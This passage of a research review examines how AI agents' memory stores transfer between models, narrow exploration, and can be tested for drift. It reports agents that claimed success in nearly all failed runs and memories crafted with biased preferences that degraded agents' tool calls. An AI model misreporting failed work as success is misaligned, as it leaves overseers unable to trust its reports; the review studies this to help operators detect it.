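*ViLoMem* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a model gaining more from other models' memories than from its own. The researchers tested models that answer questions about images. When a model got a question wrong, the system compared its answer with the correct one and wrote advice on avoiding the mistake. Some of the advice was about what to look at in an image, and some was about the reasoning. The researchers then replaced each model's memories with those of the other two models. The table shows accuracy in percent on two benchmarks.

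| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Memory from its own mistakes | Memory from the other models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU | 65.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | MMMU | 76.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | MathVista | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMMU | 74.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | MathVista | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

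The smallest model scored about 1.3 points higher on both benchmarks with the other models' memories than with its own. The two larger models did about equally well with either kind of memory. Bo and colleagues conclude that memories from stronger models contain better lessons, which a weaker model can use without further training.

However, the same two large Qwen models wrote all the advice, one for mistakes in reasoning and the other for mistakes in reading images. Exchanging the stores changed whose mistakes the advice addressed but not which models wrote it, so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of the writers' habits of wording.

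The smallest model also received advice based on the mistakes of two models instead of one, so it may have had a wider range to draw on. If the other models had finished the benchmark before the exchange, their stores could have contained advice about the questions the smallest model was about to answer. Its own store, which grew as it worked, would have had advice only about earlier questions.

Bo and colleagues also found that memories from a different task hurt performance more than memories from a different model. When Qwen3-VL-8B used only memories from other benchmarks, its MMMU accuracy fell to 65.1%, slightly below its score without memory. On five of the six benchmarks, it did worse with memories from other benchmarks than with memories from the same one.

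*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a weaker model improved substantially when it received memory built by a stronger one. The comparison was with having no memory, so it doesn't show that the weaker model's own memory would have been worse, but it does show that memory can transfer between models of different ability. In another experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B retrieved reference logs from the training set of ALFWorld, the simulated household. The success rate on test tasks rose by 32 points for GPT-4o, 37 for Claude and 28 for Qwen. Correct logs of closely related tasks can evidently help very different models.

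In the same study, retrieved logs lowered some models' scores on TravelPlanner, a harder planning task where agents plan trips under several constraints. GPT-4o's score for meeting the strictest requirements fell from 12.9 to 8.3 and Claude's fell from 33.1 to 29.6, while Qwen's rose from 7.3 to 12.7.

### Habits, ability or the quality of the summary

A difference in ability could plausibly explain the losses in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A large model may write a log that omits steps it can do easily or recommends a method that a small model can't carry out. But if ability were the only cause, the small vision model shouldn't have gained from the larger models' memory stores. The content of the notes may explain the different results. Bo and colleagues' system had the right answer when it wrote corrections, whereas Chang and colleagues' plain notes were templates based on how the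 larger model had worked.

The quality of the notes matters. Chang and colleagues kept the same pairs of logs and changed only the model that compared them and wrote the notes. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% on HumanEval with notes from the larger Qwen2.5-32B, 65.9% with its own notes and 63.4% with notes from Llama-3-8B. The MemEvolve exchange also fits this explanation, because both models did better with the same store.

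This makes the first experiment harder to interpret, because Chang and colleagues say which model produced the logs behind those notes but not which model summarised them. If each model summarised its own logs, the notes differed in who wrote them as well as in the work they described. If one model summarised all the logs, differences in wording are less likely to explain the losses.

There is little direct evidence that memories carry a model's habits of style. The own-memory advantage that remains after the crossover calculation might come from style, but it might also come from lessons that address a model's particular weaknesses. For example, if GPT-5-mini often leaves out the quotation marks around file names, it might write itself a reminder to include them. The reminder would help GPT-5-mini more than it would help a model that never makes the mistake, so it would count towards the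 own-memory advantage. An operator would still want to keep it for as long as GPT-5-mini runs the agent.

To isolate style, researchers could have one model reword another's lessons without changing their content, then test both versions with both models. None of these studies did this. The evidence so far suggests that differences in ability and note quality cause the large effects, and that habits and personal reminders together account for perhaps a point or two. That estimate comes from only a few models. The models that lost most, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, are small and date from 2024, so newer models may cope better with unfamiliar notes.

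### Replacing the model behind a store

Operators often replace models as better or cheaper ones appear. The old model's records then no longer count as the agent's own, so an availability share of 95% drops to 0% on the day of the change, even though the prompts look the same as the day before.

Kim and colleagues' results give an idea of what might happen. Suppose an operator replaces DeepSeek V3.2 with GPT-5-mini and keeps the old store. The success rate would rise slightly, from 51.1% to 51.8%, so the change would look like an improvement. But GPT-5-mini scored 51.5% with no memory at all and 54.3% with its own. The share of the benefit that survives the change is:

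(51.8 − 51.5) / (54.3 − 51.5) = 11%

The old store would have almost stopped helping, and the operator wouldn't notice without also testing the new model with an empty store. The same calculation gives 46% when GPT-5-mini takes over Qwen3-Coder's store, 60% when DeepSeek takes over GPT-5-mini's, and 100% when Qwen3-Coder takes over GPT-5-mini's. These percentages are very uncertain because each is one small difference divided by another. Still, they suggest that an operator can't assume a store will be as useful to the next model.

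An upgrade usually passes a weaker model's records to a stronger model, whereas most of these experiments tested the opposite. A stronger model may gain little from old records, and they may even lower its performance. *XferAgent* (2026) compared ways of passing experience between agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the AgentKB memory system raised accuracy from 27.6% to 28.9%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 48.2% without memory, every existing memory system tested lowered the score, while the paper's own method raised it to 52.2%.

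A model's habits can also persist after it is replaced. If the new model follows the records it retrieves, its first logs will resemble the old model's, and the software will save them as the new model's work. Someone who later counts records by author would conclude that the old model's influence was fading, even though the new records might repeat its methods. This apparent decline would also be slow in a store that already held thousands of old records.

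Deleting the whole store would remove the old model's habits but also discard useful knowledge. A record that a shopping site charges extra for delivery to islands remains true whichever model reads it, but a lesson to add up prices one at a time may exist only because the old model was bad at arithmetic, and would slow down a better one. An operator could therefore keep facts about the environment and verified logs, but test lessons about how to work before letting the new model use them.

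The operator could also have the new model repeat some of the old tasks. This requires having kept the tasks and a way to check the results, but it provides fresh logs and shows where the two models differ. It also pairs an old log with a new attempt at the same task, which Chang and colleagues' method needs. The new notes could then draw on both models, though nobody appears to have tested the method when one model replaces another.

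*Rosetta Memory* (2026) proposes adapting the records instead. Its system learns to write memories that transfer well and to present them in a form that suits the model reading them, based on a profile of that model. It outperformed existing memory systems on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources. The paper leaves longer tasks and more detailed profiles for future work, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an agent's accumulated plans and tools.

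Human-written material may be easier to carry over from one model to another. Tan and colleagues tested a short set of human-written rules on when to refuse a question. On KUQ, the rules raised the joint score by 7.9 points for DeepSeek and 8.5 for Qwen, and on UAQFact they lowered it by 2.7 points for both. The models' own memories had much less consistent effects, raising DeepSeek's average score on KUQ by 3.7 points and lowering Qwen's by 0.8. This is partly because each model built its own store, while both received the same rules. Still, testing the rules with one model would have given an operator a good idea of their effect on the other, including where they would lower the score.

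## Does reusing its own experience narrow what an agent tries?

Reusing its own experience probably narrows what an agent tries, but few experiments have measured this directly. In the clearest one, a single successful use of a tool made agents almost stop reading its documentation. Narrower behaviour can help, as it did for those agents until the tool changed.

### Three kinds of variety

Variety can refer to the logs in the store, the logs the retriever picks, or the methods the agent uses. Suppose a shopping agent's store holds 500 logs in which it found products by setting filters, paging through results or typing exact model names. If the retriever keeps returning three logs of paging, the prompts lack variety even though the store has it. Even with one log of each kind in the prompt, the agent might page through the results every time. The range of methods in the definition of drift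 refers to the methods the agent uses.

Each kind needs its own measure. For a store, researchers can average the similarity between pairs of records. For retrieval, they can check how evenly a set of test queries spreads across the records. For behaviour, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses action coverage:

action coverage = actions tried at least once / actions available

Coverage is the share of available actions an agent has tried, so an agent that has tried 4 of 10 buttons has a coverage of 40%. In such simple choice games, the paper found that models overly favour the best of the few actions they have tried. Real tasks rarely come with a complete list of possible methods, so most studies compare logs or answers instead of measuring coverage.

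### When less variety costs something

If one method is best for every task, an agent that stops using the others has learned correctly. Narrowing hurts performance when the tasks or tools change, or when the agent never tried the best method.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that earlier experience both helped and hurt agents in one experiment. Agents based on six models used small calendar, task-list and mail services. Some agents had already completed a similar task in the same conversation, and others had no earlier task. In some of the two-task runs, the service silently changed between tasks. For example, priority 1 went from highest to lowest.

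In one set of runs, the documentation gave the range of such a number but not its meaning. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents whose experience was still valid and 23% for agents whose experience was out of date. All of them could have checked the result with the services' own tools, which showed in plain words what the services had stored.

In another set, the documentation was complete. Every agent without experience searched it before making its first entry when it was the only place that listed the fields to fill in, and 70% of them did when the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of agents with experience did so, whether or not that experience was still valid. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for agents without any. They reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs, so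 a store that relied on agents' own reports would have saved nearly all these failures as successes.

This evidence directly compares agents with and without their own earlier work, but it covers only one habit, checking, and not a whole range of methods. Xu and colleagues found the same failure with memory files, retrieved notes and skills, and it became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew.

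### How an early lead can last

An agent may also keep neglecting a better method that it has already tried. A simple model, with invented numbers rather than data from real agents, illustrates how. A store holds 95 records of method A, which succeeds 80% of the time, and 5 of method B, which succeeds 90% of the time. For each task, the agent draws one record at random, applies its method, and adds a copy of the record if it succeeds.

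If the store currently holds a records of A and b of B, the next task adds on average:

- 0.8 × a/(a + b) records of A
- 0.9 × b/(a + b) records of B

Both expressions have the same denominator, which affects only the pace of growth. It drops out if progress is measured on a scale s that advances by 1/(a + b) with each task. Treating the expected growth as smooth then gives:

A = 95e^(0.8s) and B = 5e^(0.9s)

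The two methods have equally many records when e^(0.1s) = 95/5 = 19, so s = 10 × ln 19, or about 29.4. At that point each has about 1.6 × 10¹² records, or about 3 × 10¹² in total. An agent that did 1,000 tasks a day would need about ten million years to store that many. When the store reaches 10,000 records, B's share has risen only from 5% to about 8.5%.

If A succeeds only 50% of the time, the two become equal when e^(0.4s) = 19, after about 7,500 records. Saving only successes therefore corrects a large difference between methods fairly quickly but barely corrects a small one. In the slow case, the agent would use B about 60 times in its first 1,000 tasks and succeed about 54 times, which already suggests that B is better. The rule doesn't use this evidence because it only adds a copy after each success and never compares success rates.

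If the methods succeed equally often, their final shares depend on early luck. If the agent starts with one record of each, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 95 records of A and 5 of B, B's final share is usually between 2% and 10%. Sarukkai and colleagues suspected a similar effect when five runs of the same procedure ended with different success rates. The order of tasks could matter too, and *PATH-Bench* (2026) introduces a test of how an agent's task history affects its later performance.

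Retrieval by similarity differs from this model in ways that can help or harm B. If B's five records all come from gift orders, the retriever can keep finding them for new gift orders, however many records of A there are. But if a task is more similar to A's records, B's chance may be zero instead of 5%, because the retriever always picks the nearest records. Real agents also usually see several records at once and don't always follow them, although the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues describe makes copying likely when the tasks are similar.

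### Agents with and without memory

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of how widely agents explore. Two agents based on Gemini 3 Flash each went through a 25-room maze 20 times. One had no memory, and the other used Reflexion, which adds the model's comments on earlier attempts to the prompt. The Reflexion agent settled on a route to a 40-point reward and never found the room worth 80, which the agent without memory occasionally reached.

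The same researchers then had both agents play three text adventure games 50 times each. In most cases the Reflexion agent had a higher average score but a lower maximum. This fits the idea that memory narrows exploration, but the researchers did not measure variety numerically. They mapped the rooms visited in the maze, but reported only scores for the games. A high maximum can also come from one lucky attempt in 50, so an operator who needs reliable results might still prefer the agent with memory.

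*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), another study led by the same researcher, had different results. The team designed 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, and each agent played a game five or ten times in a row. The table shows the average of the agents' best scores, as a percentage of a reference score for each game.

| Model | No memory | Reflexion | Complete logs of earlier attempts |
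|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 54.7 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.7 | 53.5 | 48.7 |

Here Reflexion raised all three models' best scores. Memory may have helped more because an agent without it has to rediscover the hidden rules in every attempt. The runs were also much shorter than the 50 attempts in the adventure games, so the agents had less time to get stuck.

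The study did measure how much players repeated themselves. For two consecutive attempts with action sequences a and b:

similarity = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the total length of the matching stretches, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two sequences. If two attempts of 10 actions each share stretches totalling 6 actions, the similarity is 0.6. The average similarity was 0.54 for the human players and 0.66 for agents based on Claude Opus 5. After a drop in score, humans set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%).

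These figures don't isolate the effect of memory, because the group of agents included one with no memory between attempts. The humans were also the three highest scorers in each game, which favours people who recovered well. The difference in recovery could easily be due to chance. More varied play also isn't always better. People's best scores averaged 43.6 across all participants, below nearly every agent in the study.

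A record of failure can narrow an agent's behaviour as much as a record of success. In one log from a game about combining gems, Claude Opus 5 saw one combination fail and concluded that it should never combine gems of that level. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points, although the highest possible score was 791. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent correctly recorded that rebalancing had lowered performance, decided that rebalancing was generally ineffective, and didn't try it again.

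Avoiding options can also protect an agent. In a simulated economy called *The Energy Society* (2026), agents without information about past rounds chose harder, riskier jobs. Their results varied more, and some ran out of energy after repeated failures.

### Evidence from user preferences

The largest measured loss of variety concerns memories of what users like, not records of an agent's work. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and paired each with an open question on a related topic where the preference didn't need to decide the answer. Six models answered every question ten times, and another model sorted the answers into groups that would be equally useful to the user. The researchers then calculated the entropy:

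H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the fraction of answers in group j. Ten answers spread evenly over five groups give 2.32 bits, while nine in one group and one in another give 0.47 bits.

Compared with no memory, five memory systems reduced the number of groups by 25.0% on average and the entropy by 34.1%. About 34% of questions got ten equivalent answers, up from about 6%. Putting the complete conversation history in the prompt caused no average loss of diversity, so the information alone wasn't enough to narrow the answers. A memory system picks out the preference and presents it by itself, rather than as one conversation among many.

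The same could happen when a retriever selects three similar logs from a varied store. But agents' own logs might have a different effect, because a log mainly suggests a method rather than a particular answer, as a preference does.

### Does a crowded store give warning?

An operator can measure variety in a memory store much more easily than variety in an agent's behaviour, so it would be useful if changes in the store predicted trouble in behaviour. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) looked for such a warning sign in 805 saved copies of memory stores, built with 13 methods, that Zhang and colleagues had released with their study of lessons. For each series of copies, they identified when accuracy began to fall and when the records began to become more alike.

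Average similarity between records did not predict the fall in accuracy. The distance from each record to its nearest neighbour shrank about 50 tasks before accuracy fell, but this result wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested. At most 18 series were usable for any one measure, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

When the researchers instead used the checkpoint after peak accuracy as the reference, several measures changed earlier. Retrieval concentrated on fewer records roughly 90 to 100 tasks before that checkpoint, though only 9 to 13 series contributed to this result. Nearest-neighbour distance again changed 50 tasks before the checkpoint, but so did the number of records in the store, which is easy to count.

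Gupta and colleagues also trained two classifiers on these data and tested them on new runs of up to 5,000 crafting tasks. For stores with a size limit, which didn't collapse, 56.9% of the predictions were false alarms. For a store that did fail, only 18% of the predictions detected the failure. That store failed because it grew too large for the prompt, so it wasn't a good test of whether crowding predicts a loss of variety. The study measured accuracy throughout, not the range of methods the agents used.

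### The comparison with model collapse

A related problem, called model collapse, arises when developers train models on text or images that earlier models generated. If generated data replace the original data in each round, rare kinds of output tend to disappear. The loss is much smaller when the original data stay in the training set.

To see why, suppose both methods in the urn succeed equally often, and each round the software replaces all 100 records with 100 copies drawn at random from the previous round. The expected chance that two random draws show different methods falls by 1% per round, so 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. If the software instead keeps the original records and adds copies one at a time, the expected chance falls by only about 1% in total, however long the agent continues.

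An agent that saves its own logs usually adds to its store, so it resembles the milder case. Its model's weights also stay fixed, so deleting the records restores the original behaviour, whereas retraining changes the model itself. A test of success also brings in outside information that an agent blindly copying itself wouldn't have.

Keeping human-written demonstrations in the store helps only if the retriever still selects them, so behaviour can narrow even when nothing has been deleted. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in simulated characters that build on their own past. A character's daily prose can stay varied while its life remains stuck in the same place or relationship, even though the model's weights have not changed.

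### Deliberate exploration

The best-tested way to keep an agent trying new things is to keep track of what it hasn't tried. APEX, the system that Li and colleagues propose in the adventure-game study, keeps a map of intermediate goals and of which goals must come before others. After every few attempts, a model reads summaries of them and adds goals that the agent could have pursued but didn't. To choose its next goal, the system draws a random score for each available one, much as BEAM does for records:

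score ~ N(r̄, √(Var/n))

This is a normal distribution whose centre r̄ is the average reward from that goal. Its spread depends on how much the rewards varied (Var) and how often the agent tried the goal (n). Untried goals always come first. The table shows average scores over the last five of 50 attempts at three games.

| Agent | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
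| Reflexion | 59.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| APEX, without suggestions of untried goals | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| APEX, with occasional random choices instead of the score | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| Complete APEX | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |

In Pentari, the system suggested opening a chest that the agent had passed but never deliberately tried to open, and the average score rose from 28 to 43. Random choices did much worse than the scoring rule, so variety alone didn't explain the gain. Scores also fell when the researchers replaced the map with a plain list of the same kind of goals, so part of the gain came from better planning. The method needs tasks that divide into clear intermediate goals and that the agent can safely attempt many times.

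Another approach is to limit how long an agent can pursue one idea. According to *PACEvolve* (2026), an agent that only adds to its list of ideas tends to stick with the ones it has chosen even when they bring negligible improvement. *PACEvolve* therefore caps the number of ideas and the number of experiments per idea. It also keeps a separate, complete log to help the agent avoid repeating ideas that have already failed.

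### Changing what enters the prompt

A retriever can also avoid filling the prompt with near-duplicates. Suppose the three best matches for a laptop order all show the agent paging through results, with similarity scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, and a log that uses filters scores 0.88. A retriever that returns the top three would leave out the filter log, but one that keeps only the best match from each group of near-duplicates would include it.

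*MetaShare* (2026) retrieves a varied set of records for agents that improve their own code. It takes at most one record for each type of strategy before filling the remaining places by score. It also groups records with similar text and prefers the one that brought the largest gain. Labelling the type of strategy matters because two logs can describe the same method in different words. The system removes duplicates only during retrieval, so the store keeps all the evidence. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) instead prunes the store to keep its entries dissimilar, which saves space but could delete records that would have shown how reliable a method is.

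Keeping several independent stores helps protect against early luck. In the urn with equally good methods and one starting record of each, B has a 5% chance of ending with less than 5% of the records in any one store. With five separate stores, the chance that this happens in all of them is about one in three million. But if every store starts with 95 records of A and 5 of B, they all share that imbalance. Copying the best store over the worst, as Sarukkai and colleagues did, also makes the stores more alike.

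Reserving a place in every prompt for a human-written record would cap the use share. If the human-written records are the 5% of the store that shows method B, a random draw of four records includes at least one of them in about 19% of prompts. With a reserved place, every prompt would include one, however large the store becomes.

The content of the human-written record also matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier task with a history they had written, including a single checking step in that history prevented most of the harm from out-of-date experience, because the agents copied the check. Announcing that the tool had changed barely helped. Reserving a place for a human-written demonstration could therefore preserve a habit, such as checking, that is missing from the agent's own smooth successes. However, the demonstration would displace a closer match, and if it were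 out of date, it would mislead the agent on every task.

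## What evidence would separate useful adaptation from drift?

An operator can distinguish useful adaptation from drift only by changing what the agent retrieves and measuring the effect. Observation alone isn't enough, because the share of examples drawn from the agent's own logs could rise from 30% to 80% in either case. The agent may have collected better examples than the demonstrations, or its logs may simply have crowded the demonstrations out.

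A rising success rate doesn't settle the question if the agent grades itself, since an agent that checks its work less will tend to report more successes. Suppose an agent reports success after every task it really completes and after 99.7% of its failures, as in one part of Xu and colleagues' experiment with changing tools. If p is its real success rate, then:

reported success = p + 0.997 × (1 − p)

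The agent reports 99.8% when p is 30% and almost 100% when p is 90%, so its reports would hardly change if real success tripled or fell by two thirds.

Even a gain in verified success counts as useful adaptation only if the retrieved records caused it. Success can also rise for other reasons, for example because the operator switched to a better model or customers sent easier orders.

### What to log

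Most of the tests below depend on information that the software must save as the agent works, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each record: a person, the agent, both, or another model | Calculating the use share |
| The date of writing and of every later edit | Rebuilding the store as it was on any earlier day |
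| The model that wrote the record | Telling the current model's records from its predecessor's |
| The episodes and demonstrations behind each lesson | Tracing a lesson that has lost its origin |
| Every retrieval: the task, the record's rank and the exact text that entered the prompt | Linking records to results |
| Each task's outcome, both verified and as the agent reported it | Spotting a gap between the two |

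An operator can use these to calculate the availability share and excess use for any week. But an agent may retrieve a record without using it. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 runs of coding agents with three memory systems. The agents' success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without memory, which could mean that the records did nothing or that they helped and harmed about equally.

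An LLM judge compared each retrieved record with what the agent could already see, then followed what the agent did next. Most records were irrelevant, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. When agents acted on a record, it helped far more often than it misled them. This didn't show in success rates because 23.2% of the runs in which a record helped still failed.

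A log for this kind of analysis must therefore include the rest of the agent's prompt and its later actions. Even then, the judge can only describe what happened in a run. Finding out what the agent would have done without a particular record requires an experiment.

### The tests and their predictions

The table lists seven tests and the result each account predicts. The agent should take every test with a frozen copy of its memory store, because otherwise it could retrieve its own attempts at the test tasks.

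| Test | Useful adaptation predicts | Drift predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace own records with human-written ones matched for relevance, length and correctness | Verified success stays level or falls, and nothing else improves | Verified success, grounding or the range of methods improves |
| Restore the original store | Verified success falls | Verified success stays level or rises, or grounding or the range of methods recovers |
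| Compare verified with self-judged success over time | Both rise together | Self-judged success rises while verified success stays level or falls |
| Try held-out and changed tasks | The gain carries over to new tasks, and the agent adjusts after a change | The gain is limited to tasks like the stored ones, or the agent repeats its old method after a change |
| Check requirements found only in human documents | The agent meets them as often as before | The agent meets them less often as the use share rises |
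| Count distinct working methods | The number holds steady | The number falls |
| Swap the models | Most of the benefit survives | The benefit disappears, or the new model repeats the old one's mistakes |

Useful adaptation by definition requires both a gain in verified success and no loss elsewhere, so no single result can establish it. One clear loss is enough to establish drift if the agent's own records caused it.

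### Replacing and removing records

In a replacement test, a person writes a substitute for each of the agent's own records, covering the same kind of task at about the same length. The equal-count comparison described earlier is a stricter version of this test. The operator needs substitutes only for records that the retriever returns on the test tasks, which saves a lot of writing.

If the success test checks only the item and the price, two versions matched for correctness should both pass that test. The operator shouldn't also require both to include the delivery date, because missing dates may be what is wrong with the agent's records, and matching on dates would then remove the difference the comparison is meant to find.

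If replacing a memory changes nothing, the agent may be ignoring both versions. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) emptied agents' stored logs, shuffled their steps or swapped in logs of unrelated tasks, and performance usually dropped sharply. Similar tampering with lessons had little effect. On web tasks with a memory system that stores only lessons, removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols made little difference.

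A replacement test on lessons should therefore include a condition with meaningless filler. If the agent does equally well with its own lessons, a person's lessons and filler, the test shows only that the content of the lessons didn't matter on these tasks, not that the two sets of lessons are equally good.

Restoring the original store tests whether the accumulated records help at all. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model, task, prompt length, number of retrieved records and computation the same, so that only the accumulated experience differs. It also suggests comparing the agent's growing store with a fixed store of outside knowledge, to show whether the growth adds anything. If the agent began with human-written demonstrations, its original store can serve as the fixed one.

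Removing records sometimes has no effect because the task doesn't need them. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of robots with memory, clearing the records of a first attempt at a shell game left success on the second attempt unchanged at 86.5%. In another task, the target object moved between attempts, so remembering its old position couldn't help. On two versions of a colour-memory task, success was already close to chance, which left little room to see harm. In one case, though, keeping the memory lowered success from 18.4% to 10.2%.

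Screening the tasks first therefore helps. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compared success with and without a memory across 1,157 pairings of a memory and a task, and found no difference in 84.8% of them. Memories that contained the answer to the task helped in 36.0% of pairings, compared with 6.8% for memories paired with similar tasks they didn't answer and 9.4% for random memories. Because a memory can appear to help without containing the answer, a test of an agent's records needs a comparable control.

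### New tasks, hidden requirements and new models

Held-out tasks, whose solutions aren't in the store, show whether a gain extends beyond the tasks that produced the records, but they can't show what happens when the environment changes. Such a test would not have revealed the problem with the experienced agents that Xu and colleagues studied, because those agents failed only after the tools changed.

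Their design is a good model for a test on changed tasks. Agents that gained experience on version A of a service then worked on either A or B, and others gained it on B. The cost of outdated experience is:

cost = success with valid experience − success with outdated experience

Testing both directions matters because a model may guess one version correctly. Without any experience, agents always succeeded when the service numbered January as month 1, but in only 40% of runs when January was month 0. If the researchers had tested only one direction, they could have mistaken this habit for an effect of memory. They also wrote down the design and predictions for most conditions before running them, which makes it harder to pick a convenient interpretation afterwards.

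To test for requirements that no success check covers, someone has to read the human-written documents, list those requirements and build tasks in which following them changes the result. A person or a separate program then checks whether the agent met each requirement. The operator should report the result for each requirement separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested models after training them on harmful advice. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly while the overall score didn't move.

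For the range of methods, a person or model that doesn't know which store the agent used can sort its successful attempts by method. The entropy H of the resulting groups, calculated as for answers in the previous section, gives an effective number of methods:

effective number = 2^H

An agent that uses filters for half its purchases, and pages through results or types exact names for a quarter each, has an entropy H of 1.5 bits and an effective number of methods of 2.8. The comparison should use the same tasks with each memory store, since different tasks may call for different methods. If the effective number falls, the operator can block the agent's most-used method, for example by disabling the next-page button. An agent that switches to filters can still use another method, while one that gives up may have lost that ability.

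Swapping the models between the two memory stores tests whether the benefit depends on the model that wrote the records. The crossover calculation can remove differences in the stores' general quality, but a loss after the swap doesn't prove drift, because some records may be useful reminders of the old model's weaknesses.

### A neutral control

Removing a record changes both the content and the length of the prompt. Dabas and colleagues separated these effects by testing each agent with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a particular preference, such as impatience. The neutral ones matched the others in structure, length and level of detail. The researchers then counted how many of the important settings in a tool call had become worse than with no memories:

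degradation rate = settings that got worse / settings that matter

excess = rate with biased memories − rate with neutral memories

The rates given earlier were 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones, a difference of 0.33 to 0.78 depending on the model. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the memories, and only a small part from their presence.

The researchers refined each scenario over several attempts to maximize the effect, so the figures show how badly an agent can be affected, not how often. The memories were user preferences, so only the method carries over to an agent's own records.

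Suppose an operator suspects that a shopping agent has learned from its own logs to ignore delivery dates. The agent could attempt the same dated orders with no logs, with logs in which it checks the date, and with logs of the same length and format in which it doesn't. If it missed more dates in the third condition than in the second, the difference would come from the habit recorded in the logs. Adding human-written logs that also omit the date check would show whether the effect depends on who wrote them.

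Dabas and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased memories in 21 of their scenarios. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the degradation rate rose from 0.07 to 0.88 when a quarter of the memories were biased, and was 0.89 when all of them were. With GPT-5.4, it rose gradually to 0.31. If agents respond to their own records in the same way, for some models a use share of 25% might do nearly as much harm as one of 100%, and reducing the share from 90% to 50% would achieve little. The operator should therefore test several use shares before assuming a lower one is safer.

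### Carrying one store from task A to task B

In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested what happens to an agent's memory store when the agent's tasks change. The agent began with an empty store, worked through 200 examples of task A and then 200 of task B, and saved records of its successes and failures throughout. In ALFWorld, task A was to put an object somewhere, and task B also required cleaning the object first. In BabyAI, a simulated set of rooms, task A mixed several kinds of instruction, such as picking up an object or opening a door, and task B was always to find an object.

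The researchers measured two effects on separate test tasks:

forward transfer = success on B after A and B − success on B after B alone

backward transfer = success on A after A and B − success on A after A alone

Negative forward transfer means old records interfere with new work. Negative backward transfer, which the researchers call forgetting, means new records interfere with old work. The table shows forward transfer for two forms of record, with success rates in percent.

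| Environment and form of record | No memory | B after B alone | B after A and B | Forward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full logs | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, lessons | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, full logs | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, lessons | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

Full logs of task A made the agent worse at task B. In one case, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a log of putting a bowl away without washing it. It decided that the bowl was probably clean because it had been on a dining table, and failed the task. In ALFWorld, success dropped by 26.1 points on tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory, but rose by 4.6 points on tasks it could already do.

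Hu and colleagues conclude that lessons are safer to reuse than full logs. The ALFWorld results support this less strongly than the transfer scores suggest, because the agent's final scores were almost the same with either form (71.0% and 72.0%). The gain was larger with lessons mainly because the agent started from a lower score. The best result came from full logs of task B alone, which suggests that keeping logs of different tasks separate might work better than turning them all into lessons.

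When the agent learned the harder task first, the old records did much less harm. Forward transfer ranged from −2.5 to +7.5 points.

Forgetting was clearest in BabyAI when the software stored each lesson separately instead of bundling the lessons from each attempt. Success on task A fell by 10 points after the agent worked on task B, although nobody had deleted anything. The store had filled with nearly identical advice about searching rooms, and the retriever returned it instead of the older lessons that suited task A.

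The same design had the highest forward transfer in the study, at +15 points, but this took the agent from 32.0% to 47.0%, still below the 49% it achieved with no memory. Studies should therefore report a no-memory result alongside a transfer score.

An operator could apply this design to human-written demonstrations by treating the jobs the demonstrations cover as task A and the agent's current work as task B. If the agent gets worse at task A while the demonstrations are still in the store, it is probably retrieving its own records instead. Hu and colleagues' stores contained no human-written records, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

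### How many tasks a test needs

Small tests can easily miss the differences that matter. If an operator tries two stores on separate sets of tasks, the number of tasks needed for each store is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

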